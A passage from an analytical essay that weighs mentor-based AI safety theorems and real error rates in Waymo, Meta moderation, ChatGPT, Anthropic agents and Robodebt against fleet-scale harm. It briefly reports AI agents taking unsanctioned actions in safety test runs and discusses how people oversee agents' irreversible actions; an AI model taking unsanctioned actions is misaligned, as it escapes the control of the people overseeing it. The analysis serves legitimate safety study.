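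The exemption for the mentor is also wider than it looks. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much reward. The agent ends up favouring heads at any level of pessimism. If the mentor made every choice, an outside observer would be unlikely to become 99 percent certain that the coin is biased, but with the agent this is sure to happen. Theorem 11 presumably covers this event, because counting heads is easy. If it does, the mentor probably makes the toss that brings the observer to 99 percent, after the agent's choices have brought the observer close. Extra heads are harmless here, but an event that is rare under the mentor can become certain under an agent that satisfies all of these theorems.

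Theorem 11 also covers only one agent. If a million copies each have a lifetime failure chance of up to 1 in 10,000, the expected number of failures is up to 100. Making 1 − β another 10,000 times smaller would reduce that to at most 0.01, so a designer could in principle make the fleet much safer than its mentors. But even if each copy asks for help only 1,000 times in its lifetime, the mentors will make a billion decisions. At one harmful error per million decisions, they would be expected to cause 1,000 harms that are exempt from the theorem's guarantee.

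Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent starts with more belief in the true model. Copies of the agent could share that experience, which would cut the number of requests to the mentor. The mentor's error rate still applies to every step the mentor takes during that initial period.

### An agent that imitates

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) removes rewards. Its agent only tries to act as its mentor would, so the aim is for events to unfold much as they would have if the mentor had acted throughout.

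The imitator keeps many candidate models of the mentor, each of which gives a probability for every action. It uses only the models whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and every more probable one. It then takes each action with a probability equal to the lowest that any of these models gives. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the mentor with the remaining probability.

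For example, suppose two models of a doctor remain. One gives her a 70 percent chance of prescribing drug A and a 30 percent chance of prescribing drug B, while the other gives each drug 50 percent. The imitator prescribes A 50 percent of the time and B 30 percent of the time, and asks the doctor the remaining 20 percent of the time.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agency, where an employee recommends restaurants to three clients who quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. The imitator considered about half a million possible employees. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it averaged 487 requests for help per run, and no client ever quit. Clients wanted a recommendation at about three in eight steps, so the imitator asked for help with roughly 4 percent of recommendations.

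Theorem 5, the most important theorem for safety, limits how likely an event can be under the imitator if it would have been very unlikely under the mentor. Cohen and colleagues were most concerned with extremely rare events. They argue that a rise in the chance of something bad from 1 percent to 2 percent is much less worrying than a rise from one in a billion to 1 percent, because people usually keep the chance of truly devastating events well below 1 percent and may have very good reasons to.

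The theorem applies only to runs in which the true model of the mentor always remains among the models the imitator is considering. This happens with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is now the probability the imitator initially gives the true model. If α is 0.01 and w is 0.1, up to one run in ten falls outside the guarantee.

For the other runs, the strength of the bound depends on a quantity s, equal to the number of possible actions times (24/w + 12)/α³. With two actions and the same values of α and w, s is 504 million. One can work out from the proof that the bound falls below 100 percent only if the mentor's own probability of the event over T steps is less than

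exp(−(T²s)^(1/3))

where exp(x) means e to the power x. Over 1,000 steps, that is about e^(−80,000), or a decimal point followed by more than 34,000 zeros. A mentor with a harmful error rate of one in a million has about a 0.1 percent chance of causing harm in 1,000 steps, so the theorem gives no protection at all.

Over a million steps, the mentor's chance of causing harm rises to 63 percent, while the probability needed for a useful bound drops to about e^(−8,000,000). Even a single step requires a probability below about e^(−796). More favourable settings, with α at 0.1 and w at 0.5, still require about e^(−4,900) over 1,000 steps and leave up to a fifth of runs uncovered. No human error rate is anywhere near this low. Theorem 5 is useful mainly for things the mentor would never do, because the imitator never does them either in the runs the theorem covers.

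This weakness probably lies more in the proof than in the imitator. Theorem 1, which limits how often the imitator asks for help, depends on the same s. In the travel agency, if every possible employee started with equal weight, s would be about 2 × 10^50, and the imitator could ask at every step for that many steps without exceeding Theorem 1's limit. In practice, it asked 487 times. Cohen and colleagues say they don't know whether a better bound is possible. They also acknowledge that they have no general guidance on choosing α and that, in many settings, no candidate model will match the true mentor exactly.

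An inequality in the proof is more useful for ordinary errors. As long as the true model is among those the imitator is considering, the imitator is at most 1 + θ times as likely as the mentor to take any given action, where θ is its chance of asking at that step. Since θ can't be more than 1, the imitator is at most twice as likely as the mentor to take a harmful action. If the mentor's harmful error rate is at most one in a million in every situation, the expected number of harms over ten million steps is at most 10 for the mentor and, while the condition holds, at most 20 for the imitator.

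So the imitator is reasonably guaranteed to be about as reliable as a person, at least where a single action causes the harm, but premise 1 already assumes this. A million such imitators, each taking ten million steps, could cause up to 20 million harms without violating the guarantee. The condition "in every situation" is also hard to meet, because an imitator could end up in situations that the mentor would have avoided and where the mentor makes more mistakes.

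### Comparing chances of survival

In their 2024 paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues define the agent's regret as the mentor's chance of getting through a sequence of situations without a catastrophe, minus the agent's chance of doing the same. They want the total regret, not just the average per step, to approach zero as the horizon grows. This is possible because the agent's settings depend on the planned horizon, so an agent that will run longer is more careful from the start.

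The paper's first result, Theorem 4.1, is that in general an agent that asks its mentor less and less often can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is certain to avoid one. The proof multiplies small risks. Suppose each situation falls into one of 10,000 sections, and in each section one of two actions is perfectly safe while the other carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. The safe action varies from section to section without any pattern, so asking in one section reveals nothing about the others. An agent that has asked in only a few sections must guess in the rest and will be wrong about half the time.

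In Plaut and colleagues' construction, the risk of a wrong action also shrinks towards the edges of each section, so the agent's average risk is only about 1 in 80,000 per step. No single choice is very dangerous, but the risk accumulates, and over a million steps the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 270,000.

Theorem 5.2 shows that the problem is solvable under two conditions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if no mistake were catastrophic, and an action that the mentor would take in one situation must be almost as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues (2025) call the second condition local generalization. They give the example of spots on an X-ray, where a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer.

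The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, consults the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. It also consults the mentor before taking an action if the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The reweighting keeps mistakes rare, and the comparison with earlier situations keeps each mistake from being very dangerous.

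Under these assumptions, regret and the rate of asking both approach zero. The speed depends heavily on D, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Apart from constants, the upper bound on regret after T steps is T^(−1/(2D+1)) × log T. If D is 1, the bound is about 0.14 for a million steps and 0.02 for a billion. If D is 10, it stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until T reaches about 10^42. The constants could change these numbers a great deal, but ten dimensions is very few for describing a hospital patient or a busy road.

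### When the mentor will eventually fail

Even a perfect version of this guarantee weakens when the mentor is human. The next table assumes a mentor who causes a catastrophe once in a million steps and an agent whose regret is at most one percentage point.

| Steps | Mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Lowest chance the agent could have |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| 100,000 | 90.5% | 89.5% |
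| 1 million | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 0% |

Over ten million steps, the mentor is almost certain to fail, so the agent can't do much worse. Even an agent that caused a catastrophe on its first step would have a regret of only 0.005 percentage points, so an agent can almost meet the standard however reckless it is.

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee "becomes trivial" if the mentor's chance of survival goes to zero as the horizon grows. They respond that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. They add that because their theorem includes a rate of convergence, it can still bound how quickly the agent becomes unsafe, even if the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe.

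On the first point, "almost always safe" must cover the whole horizon, so a person can be a suitable mentor for one deployment but not another. At Vance's rough rate for drivers, one fatal error in ten billion decisions, a mentor would have a 99.9 percent chance of making ten million decisions without a fatal error, but would be virtually certain to make one over a trillion. Under the first reply, a large fleet therefore needs mentors far more reliable than people, and without them the second reply rules out the deployment. That is a reasonable position on catastrophes, but it gives up the appealing idea that matching a good professional is enough.

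The third reply is stronger than it first appears, because Theorem 5.3 applies the same shrinking limit to the sum of the step-by-step risks. The agent's expected number of catastrophes can therefore be only slightly higher than the mentor's. The sum counts every step, as if work could continue after a catastrophe. A reckless agent with a one-in-a-thousand risk per step would have a total of 10,000 over ten million steps, compared with the mentor's ten. Its regret measured by the sum would be 9,990, even though its chance of survival would be only slightly lower than the mentor's.

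Plaut and colleagues' algorithm is therefore not reckless, even where the survival comparison allows recklessness. If the limit is small, the algorithm keeps the agent close to the mentor's total of ten expected catastrophes, but it doesn't reduce that total. A thousand copies, each running for ten million steps, would together have about 10,000 expected catastrophes.

### Traps and rewards

The 2024 paper leaves out two things that matter for a real deployment. Its agent only has to avoid catastrophe, not do anything useful. The paper also compares the agent with a mentor placed in the situations the agent encounters, so if the agent gradually gets itself into a worse position, the mentor has to start from there too.

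In the 2025 follow-up on irreversible dynamics, Plaut and colleagues instead start the agent and mentor in the same state and let each one's own actions determine where it goes next. If the mentor reaches a state with permanently high reward and the agent falls into one with no reward, the agent loses a full unit of reward at nearly every step, so falling into a trap now counts against it for the rest of the run.

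Their main result, Theorem 10, shows that an agent can come close to the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often, even if some mistakes are irreversible and no situation ever repeats exactly. The assumptions are similar to those of the 2024 paper. However, the guarantee covers only average reward, so the total shortfall may keep growing. Apart from constants and a logarithm, the limit on the total shortfall over T steps is T^((2D+1)/(2D+2)). With D at 1, that is about 32,000 units of reward over a million steps and 5.6 million over a billion, while the limit on the average shortfall per step falls from about 3 percent to 0.6 percent.

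For someone who cares about how many people are harmed, the total matters more. The paper's separate limit on catastrophic risk is better in this respect, because under it the total shrinks as the planned horizon grows.

The follow-up also improves the survival comparison by measuring regret as the difference between the logarithms of the mentor's and the agent's survival chances. When that difference is small, the ratio of the chances is close to 1. If the mentor has a 0.005 percent chance of surviving ten million steps, an agent with a regret of 0.01 on this measure must have at least about 99 percent of the mentor's chance, so a reckless agent no longer meets the guarantee. This version requires every action to have some minimum chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the guarantee weakens as that minimum gets smaller.

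But the mentor remains the benchmark. Plaut and colleagues allow the mentor to make mistakes, and an agent that makes the same mistakes equally often has no regret. They mention earlier work by Kosoy in which an agent can learn to do better than its mentor and approach the best possible reward, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That guarantee therefore does not cover a mentor who is occasionally dangerous.

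Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to judge perfectly how similar two situations are, which amounts to detecting every unfamiliar situation, and researchers are still far from doing that. In complex settings, the number of requests for help also grows almost as fast as the number of steps.

### How many mentors a fleet would need

The theorems all assume the mentor is available whenever the agent asks, but a large fleet could easily overwhelm its human mentors. Plaut and colleagues' limit on requests grows at about the same rate as their limit on lost reward. If D is 1 and the constants are ignored, an agent that takes a million steps may ask about 32,000 times. A million copies that each learn separately could ask 32 billion times in total. Answering them at the invented worker's pace of 1.76 million decisions per career would take about 18,000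 careers.

If the copies could pool what they learn, so that the fleet's trillion decisions counted as one long sequence, the limit would drop sharply, to about a billion requests, or 570 careers. But copies that act at the same moment can't learn from one another's answers in time, so a real fleet would fall somewhere between the pooled and unpooled limits. With D at 10, even the pooled fleet might have to ask the mentor about roughly 28 percent of its decisions, which would take some 160,000 careers.

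Plaut and colleagues' theorems also assume a single mentor with a fixed policy, who always gives the same answer in the same situation. Several hundred people with different training, some of them tired, would sometimes give different answers.

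## Small error rates in systems already in wide use

The mentor theorems concern hypothetical agents, but companies and governments have published figures on real systems that make large numbers of decisions. Robotaxis, content moderation, chatbots, software agents and an Australian welfare scheme are each relevant to a different part of the argument. None of their operators publishes a rate of harmful errors per decision. Waymo counts crashes per mile and Meta counts wrong removals, while the best-known figures on chatbots and agents aren't error rates.

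### Robotaxis

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, the taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crashes with those of people driving in the same areas. The totals below are calculated from the crash rates and reductions it reports.

| Crashes with | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's total | Total at the human rate |
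|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 182 | about 1,023 |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 | about 437 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 | about 58 |

Waymo's cars therefore seem to do better than premise 1 assumes. The company analysed its own record, but it was fairly careful. The human figures leave out freeways, because Waymo has driven few miles there, and give more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. Waymo also raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. It counted crashed vehicles, not crashes, for both its own cars and human drivers. A police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with the number of human crashes would have made Waymo look nearly twice as bad.

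The method passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Outsiders still depend on the company for mileage data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the IIHS, which American insurers fund, points out that companies must report their crashes to the government but not their miles.

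Three serious crashes are too few to give a precise estimate of the reduction. A fleet whose true average was anywhere from about 0.6 to 9 could have had three by chance, so the real reduction could be between roughly 85 and 99 percent. The count may also rise, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time.

Waymo's crash counts also don't measure how often its software makes errors, because they include every crash its cars were in, regardless of fault, and Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault. Its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes (88 against an expected 169). In some of those 88, another driver presumably hit the Waymo. If so, the software's rate of harmful errors is lower than its crash rate, though the same is true of the human drivers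 in the benchmark.

Those people include impaired and distracted drivers, as Vance's road figures did. Waymo uses a stricter model in some of its other research, but can't calculate a crash rate from it because nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers drive.

Nobody can yet tell whether the taxis cause fewer deaths. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, slightly above the figure Vance started from. At that rate, 271 million miles would result in roughly three deaths. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison and doesn't report deaths separately. It also advises against using a national average, because crash rates vary widely by location.

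### Five driving lifetimes a week

Waymo described 127 million miles as more than 150 human driving lifetimes in a post that appears in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). That puts one lifetime at no more than about 850,000 miles. National driving figures give a similar estimate. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, or about 13,600 miles for each of roughly 235 million licensed drivers. At that rate, a person would drive a little over 800,000 miles in 60 years.

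Waymo says that its fleet drives over 4 million miles a week, so it gets through nearly five driving lifetimes every week.

At the national death rate, about one death occurs for every hundred driving lifetimes. Most drivers will never be involved in a fatal crash and can reasonably think of themselves as safe. A fleet with the same death rate and Waymo's mileage would have a death about every five months.

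Someone who drove 850,000 miles at Waymo's rate would have a better than even chance of never being in an injury crash. Waymo's fleet drives 4 million miles a week, so it is in two or three injury crashes a week. People driving the same distance would be in about 15, so if Waymo's trips replace human driving, they greatly reduce the number of injury crashes.

Cheap, convenient taxis may lead to more driving. Waymo's cars have injury crashes at 18 percent of the human rate, so they would add to the total only if they drove more than about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced. Waymo wrongly argues that a rise of over 80 percent in total mileage would be enough to cause a net increase in crashes, and calls even that unrealistic. For trips that replace driving, its case is therefore stronger than it claims. For trips that people would otherwise have made by train, or not at all, nearly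 all the crash risk is new, however good the software is. Waymo's crash data can't be used to tell the two kinds of trip apart.

### The school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing, because children may be crossing the road. In September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for one but drove on too soon, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Officials in Austin, Texas, then reported more cases. The taxis sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove on.

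On November 24, the regulator wrote to Waymo about 19 documented incidents in Austin. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025) asked whether the company had stopped operating while children were getting on and off buses, as the school district had requested. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed a November 17 update had made its cars better than human drivers around buses.

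In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), all of them already had the new software, so the recall took no cars off the road.

The update didn't end the problem. The district's lawyer complained that five of the 19 incidents had come after Waymo sent the district a letter reassuring it about earlier software changes, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that the district had counted 24 violations by mid-January 2026. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is investigating an incident on January 12 and others like it.

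Waymo had driven 21.1 million miles in Austin by June 2026. Over that distance, 24 school bus violations would average one every 880,000 miles, or about one per driving lifetime. The true rate was higher, because the fleet had already reached 24 violations by January, when it had driven fewer miles. Even so, a person who illegally passed a school bus a few times in 60 years would get at most a fine or two, and no federal agency would investigate their driving.

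The regulator treated more than 3,000 Waymo cars as one driver with one fault, which made sense because every car ran the same software. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. That low average didn't resolve the problem, because the fleet kept committing violations in one recognizable kind of situation.

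This supports premise 4, but less than it first seems. American law uses recalls for any vehicle defect, including faulty brakes that have hurt nobody, so NHTSA was applying its usual product rules and didn't have to decide how many violations a fleet may commit. The case also shows an advantage of running the same software in every car, because Waymo updated the whole fleet within weeks, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 taxi drivers. The later violations suggest that the new software was better but still not good enough.

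### Posts removed by mistake

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses automated systems and human reviewers to remove posts that break its rules. In January 2025, it announced that it had been making too many mistakes. It had removed millions of pieces of content a day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate. Even at two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 wrongful removals daily.

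Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives newer figures. More than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct. Meta describes this as about one wrong removal in ten, and also as less than one wrong removal for every 1,000 pieces of content that people produced. The second rate is about a hundred times lower because it divides the same mistakes by all the content people produced, not just the content Meta removed.

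Either figure can be a fair error rate, depending on what counts as a decision. If only removals count, the rate is one in ten. If software scans every post, then leaving a post up is also a decision, and the lower figure is closer to the chance that a decision is a wrong removal. But then leaving up a post that breaks the rules is also an error, and neither figure includes those errors.

Meta reported a volume of hundreds of billions of pieces of content in the quarter. In *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, an article for the conservative news site The Post Millennial, Nightingale reports more than 36.5 million wrong removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that is about 570,000 a day, or between six and seven a second. These numbers fit Meta's percentages, since they imply roughly five million removals a day.

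The effect on each person who posts is much smaller. If people produced at least 200 billion pieces of content in the quarter, Meta wrongly removed at most about one in 3,800. At that rate, someone who wrote three posts or comments a day would lose one by mistake about every three and a half years. Most people would hardly think about it, although it might matter more to them if the post advertised their business. Meta can also correct many of these mistakes by restoring the post, so the expected number of harms is the right measure here.

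Meta doesn't separate its software's mistakes from those of its reviewers, so the figures don't show whether the software meets the human standard assumed in premise 1. Meta does report that in one test, new language models were better than both its existing software and its human reviewers at spotting scammers who impersonate celebrities.

Meta reduced the total partly by making fewer decisions. From January 2025, it focused its automated searches on illegal content and serious violations, and relied more on users to report lesser ones before it acted. In its first-quarter report, it said it had halved its mistakes in the United States. The drawback of such a change is that more bad posts stay up. In the third quarter, nudity and graphic violence became more common on both platforms, as did bullying on Facebook. Meta says this was largely because it had changed how it trains the reviewers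 who label the samples. If that is right, the figures don't show how much harmful content Meta accepted in exchange for fewer wrong removals.

### Chatbot users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress when they talk to ChatGPT. The numbers of people below are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the figure in Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*.

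| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People a week | Share of messages | Fall in unsatisfactory answers after an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 65% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 65% |
| Heavy emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | about 80% |

Some people fall into more than one group. For suicide, the share of messages covers a wider range of signs, including indirect ones, than the share of users.

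News coverage focused on the numbers of users, which don't measure how often the model makes mistakes. The 1.2 million is a count of users in situations where a mistake could be very serious. If each of those users counts as one consultation, ChatGPT has as many such consultations in a week as a doctor has of all kinds in nearly eight careers.

The table's last column is the only one about errors, and it gives the change in the error rate but not the starting rate. A 65 percent fall could therefore leave almost any number of errors. ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and 0.05 percent of that is 1.3 million messages a day with signs of suicidal thoughts. If the older model answered one in 100 of these badly, the new one would answer about 4,600 badly each day. If the older rate was one in 10,000, the number would be about 46.

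OpenAI does publish absolute results from tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, its automated graders judged 91 percent of the new model's answers satisfactory, up from 77 percent. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to make its models fail, so the remaining 9 percent can't be applied to the 1.3 million messages to get an estimate of 117,000 bad answers a day. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that some of the newer tests were built around cases that existing models handled badly, and that their error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The real rate is probably well below 9 percent, but OpenAI gives no figure for it.

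The estimates of distress are uncertain as well. When something is very rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches all of them but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless messages. About ten of every eleven flagged messages would be harmless. OpenAI compares the problem to medical testing for rare diseases, and says its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

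It is also hard to decide which answers are bad. Clinicians who rated the model's answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. When experts disagree about roughly one answer in four, an error rate of one in 1,000 depends heavily on who rates the answers. An unsatisfactory answer may also be harmless, perhaps just a little cold, and one that every clinician approves of may still fail to help.

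ChatGPT is clearly used on an enormous scale, and OpenAI appears to have reduced its error rate a lot. There are no public figures for how many people have been harmed or how often humans make comparable errors. Friends, relatives and doctors also sometimes respond badly to people in distress, and some of ChatGPT's users may have nobody else to tell.

### Actions that nobody can undo

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls by AI agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. About 0.8 percent of the calls appeared irreversible; Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer.

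That is about 8,000 actions in the sample, but they aren't necessarily mistakes. An email that can't be recalled may be exactly what the customer needed. Estimating the number of irreparable harms would require knowing how often irreversible actions are wrong and how much damage the wrong ones do, and Anthropic measured neither.

The share of actions that are irreversible helps show where errors would matter most. If a fleet made a billion decisions a month, as Anthropic's internal agents did in August 2026, and 0.8 percent were irreversible, it would take eight million irreversible actions each month. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 100,000 for those actions, 80 would be mistakes, nearly all of them probably minor. The eight million is only an illustration, because Anthropic's internal agents may well differ from its customers' agents.

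Even when irreversible actions are rare, a long task can be likely to include one. If they were spread evenly across all work, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55 percent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice they must be concentrated in certain jobs. An agent that answers customers' emails takes one every few minutes, while one that edits code on a private copy may never take any.

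Anthropic also looked for protection against mistakes. About 80 percent of the actions came from agents with some visible safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a person involved in some way. The 73 percent figure is an upper bound, because the checks showed that the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none. A person appeared to be involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

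People can approve fewer of an AI's actions in advance and still oversee it. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and very experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users also interrupted it in about 9 percent of its turns, compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to switch from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This probably works for errors that show up while someone can still fix them, but it works less well for emails that are sent before anyone reads them.

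Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in the study. Claude itself classified the actions, and the researchers couldn't check the underlying data because of privacy rules. They also couldn't always tell real actions from tests, and they believe many of the actions that looked riskiest were security exercises. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test the result and undo it, so the share of actions that can't be undone may rise as agents spread to other work.

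In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. The test conditions differ from ordinary use, so this result doesn't measure how often such actions occur in deployment.

### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The scheme applied a simple rule to tax records and didn't involve AI in the modern sense. The resulting scandal led to a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry.

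The rule was income averaging, which spreads a year's income evenly across its fortnights. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a whole year. Suppose someone earns 26,000 Australian dollars in six months, loses their job, and honestly reports no income during the next six months on benefits. Averaging assigns them 1,000 dollars in every fortnight of the year, so they appear to have hidden 13,000 dollars.

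This situation was common. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* describes data that the social policy professor Peter Whiteford analysed for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Three-quarters of those affected received one of two benefits, for unemployed people and for young people, and only 20 to 40 percent of people on those benefits had any earnings while receiving them. For the others, any income in the tax records came from another part of the year, and averaging would wrongly move some of it into the weeks on benefits. The Commission found that the scheme's use of averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

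Officials had used averaging to calculate fortnightly income before Robodebt, according to the Commission's list of five differences between the scheme and earlier practice, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces. The larger changes were in how officials used averaging and who had to check the result. Previously, a mismatch between tax records and a person's own reports was only a reason to look more closely. Under Robodebt, the tax figure could establish a debt without confirmation from the employer or the recipient, and the recipient had to disprove it.

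According to the Commission, as quoted by the law blog barnoldlaw (2023), the earlier reviews numbered about 20,000 a year, and officials chose the files with the biggest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer went through each file and gathered further information before deciding whether there was a debt.

The government raised 1.73 billion dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people over the scheme's four and a half years, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. That is about 90,000 people a year. The government must have reviewed each person's case in some form, so the number of reviews must have risen at least fourfold. The increase was probably much greater, because not every review ends in a debt.

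Removing the officers probably did more damage than the increase in volume alone would suggest. In a hypothetical example, averaging produces a false debt in half of all reviews, and officers catch nine in ten of them. With 20,000 reviews a year, 1,000 people receive false debts. If the government drops the check and carries out 90,000 reviews, 45,000 people receive them. False debts increase 45-fold, although the faulty rule hasn't changed and there are only four and a half times as many reviews. The real error rate may have risen further, since the government could only expand the scheme by including weaker cases than those officers used to pick.

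Ministers long maintained that nothing important had changed. In a speech, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out the Commission's finding of "constant misrepresentation" on this point (Coade, 2023). At least one senior official had seen the problem at the time. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* quotes her email to the head of her department about "a very dramatic change" in how officials assessed income and calculated debts.

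Many of the harms were hard to repair. People took out loans or drew on their retirement savings to pay debts they didn't owe. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that the Commission linked the debts to the suicides of two young men and was confident there had been other such tragedies. Paying the money back can't undo those deaths, so errors that look like bookkeeping mistakes can be catastrophic.

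Spreading the decisions over several years did not limit the damage either, although it gave the government plenty of time to stop. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019.

Robodebt is poor evidence about an AI system with a human-level error rate, because the scheme was much worse than the officials it replaced. Automation also wasn't the only cause of the harm. Services Australia, the agency that now runs the benefits system, lists a manual process among the scheme's early stages, and ministers and senior officials chose to continue the scheme despite warnings. But IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did."

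### The five systems compared

Waymo's record is the only one of the five that allows a direct comparison with a human error rate.

| System | Published rate | Exposure | Harm | What the case does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's robotaxis | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers | Over 4 million miles a week | Two or three injury crashes a week, compared with about 15 at the human rate | Whether the cars cause fewer deaths, and how many crashes were their fault |
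| Meta's content moderation | About one removal in ten is wrong | Roughly 5 million removals a day | About 570,000 wrong removals a day | Whether human reviewers alone would do better, and how many bad posts stay up |
| ChatGPT and users in distress | None, only a fall of 65 to 80 percent in unsatisfactory answers | About 1.2 million users a week with signs of suicidal planning or intent | Unknown | How often the model answers badly |
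| Agents built on Anthropic's models | None, only that 0.8 percent of actions appear irreversible | 998,481 actions in the sample | Unknown | How many irreversible actions were mistakes |
| Robodebt | None, but the averaging was neither accurate nor lawful | At least 90,000 reviews a year, up from about 20,000 | 1.73 billion Australian dollars in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, and at least two suicides | What happens when an automated system is as accurate as the officials it replaces |

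## When the total harm becomes intolerable

Robodebt did intolerable harm, but mainly because its rule was bad and nobody checked the results. Premise 4 raises the harder question of whether people who tolerate an error rate in one another may reasonably reject the same rate in a fleet of AI systems.

### More decisions also do more good

Suppose each decision by the hypothetical fleet does 10 cents of good, and one in ten million does $100,000 of damage. The damage averages one cent per decision, so the average net benefit is nine cents. At 100 million decisions a day, the fleet does $3.65 billion of good and $365 million of damage in a year. Ten times as many decisions would multiply both totals by ten, and the ratio would still be ten to one.

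If that is right, the total harm is the wrong number to look at. The billionth decision has the same chances of helping and hurting as the first, so if the first was worth making, the billionth is too. Anyone who wants to stop the fleet after a certain number of harms has to explain why the next person should be denied a service that was good enough for everyone before them.

A limit on total harm would also rule out things that nearly everyone wants. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001 by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, discusses electricity. Electricity kills people every year, but it saves many more by lighting and heating homes and powering lifts and life-support machines.

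The arithmetic of this objection is sound, but the objection depends on assuming that extra decisions are as useful as earlier ones, that the thousandth harm is no worse than the first, and that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. The argument about scale still holds where any of these assumptions is false.

### Decisions replaced and decisions added

An AI fleet might not add any harm. If it takes over decisions that people already made and errs as often as they did, the total harm stays the same. It is then fair to compare the fleet with the whole workforce it replaces, just as we would compare robotaxis with the drivers they replace.

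In a hypothetical country, doctors write a billion prescriptions a year, and one in a million kills the patient. An AI system then starts prescribing with the same error rate.

| What the AI system does | Prescriptions by doctors | Prescriptions by AI | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1 billion | 0 | 1,000 |
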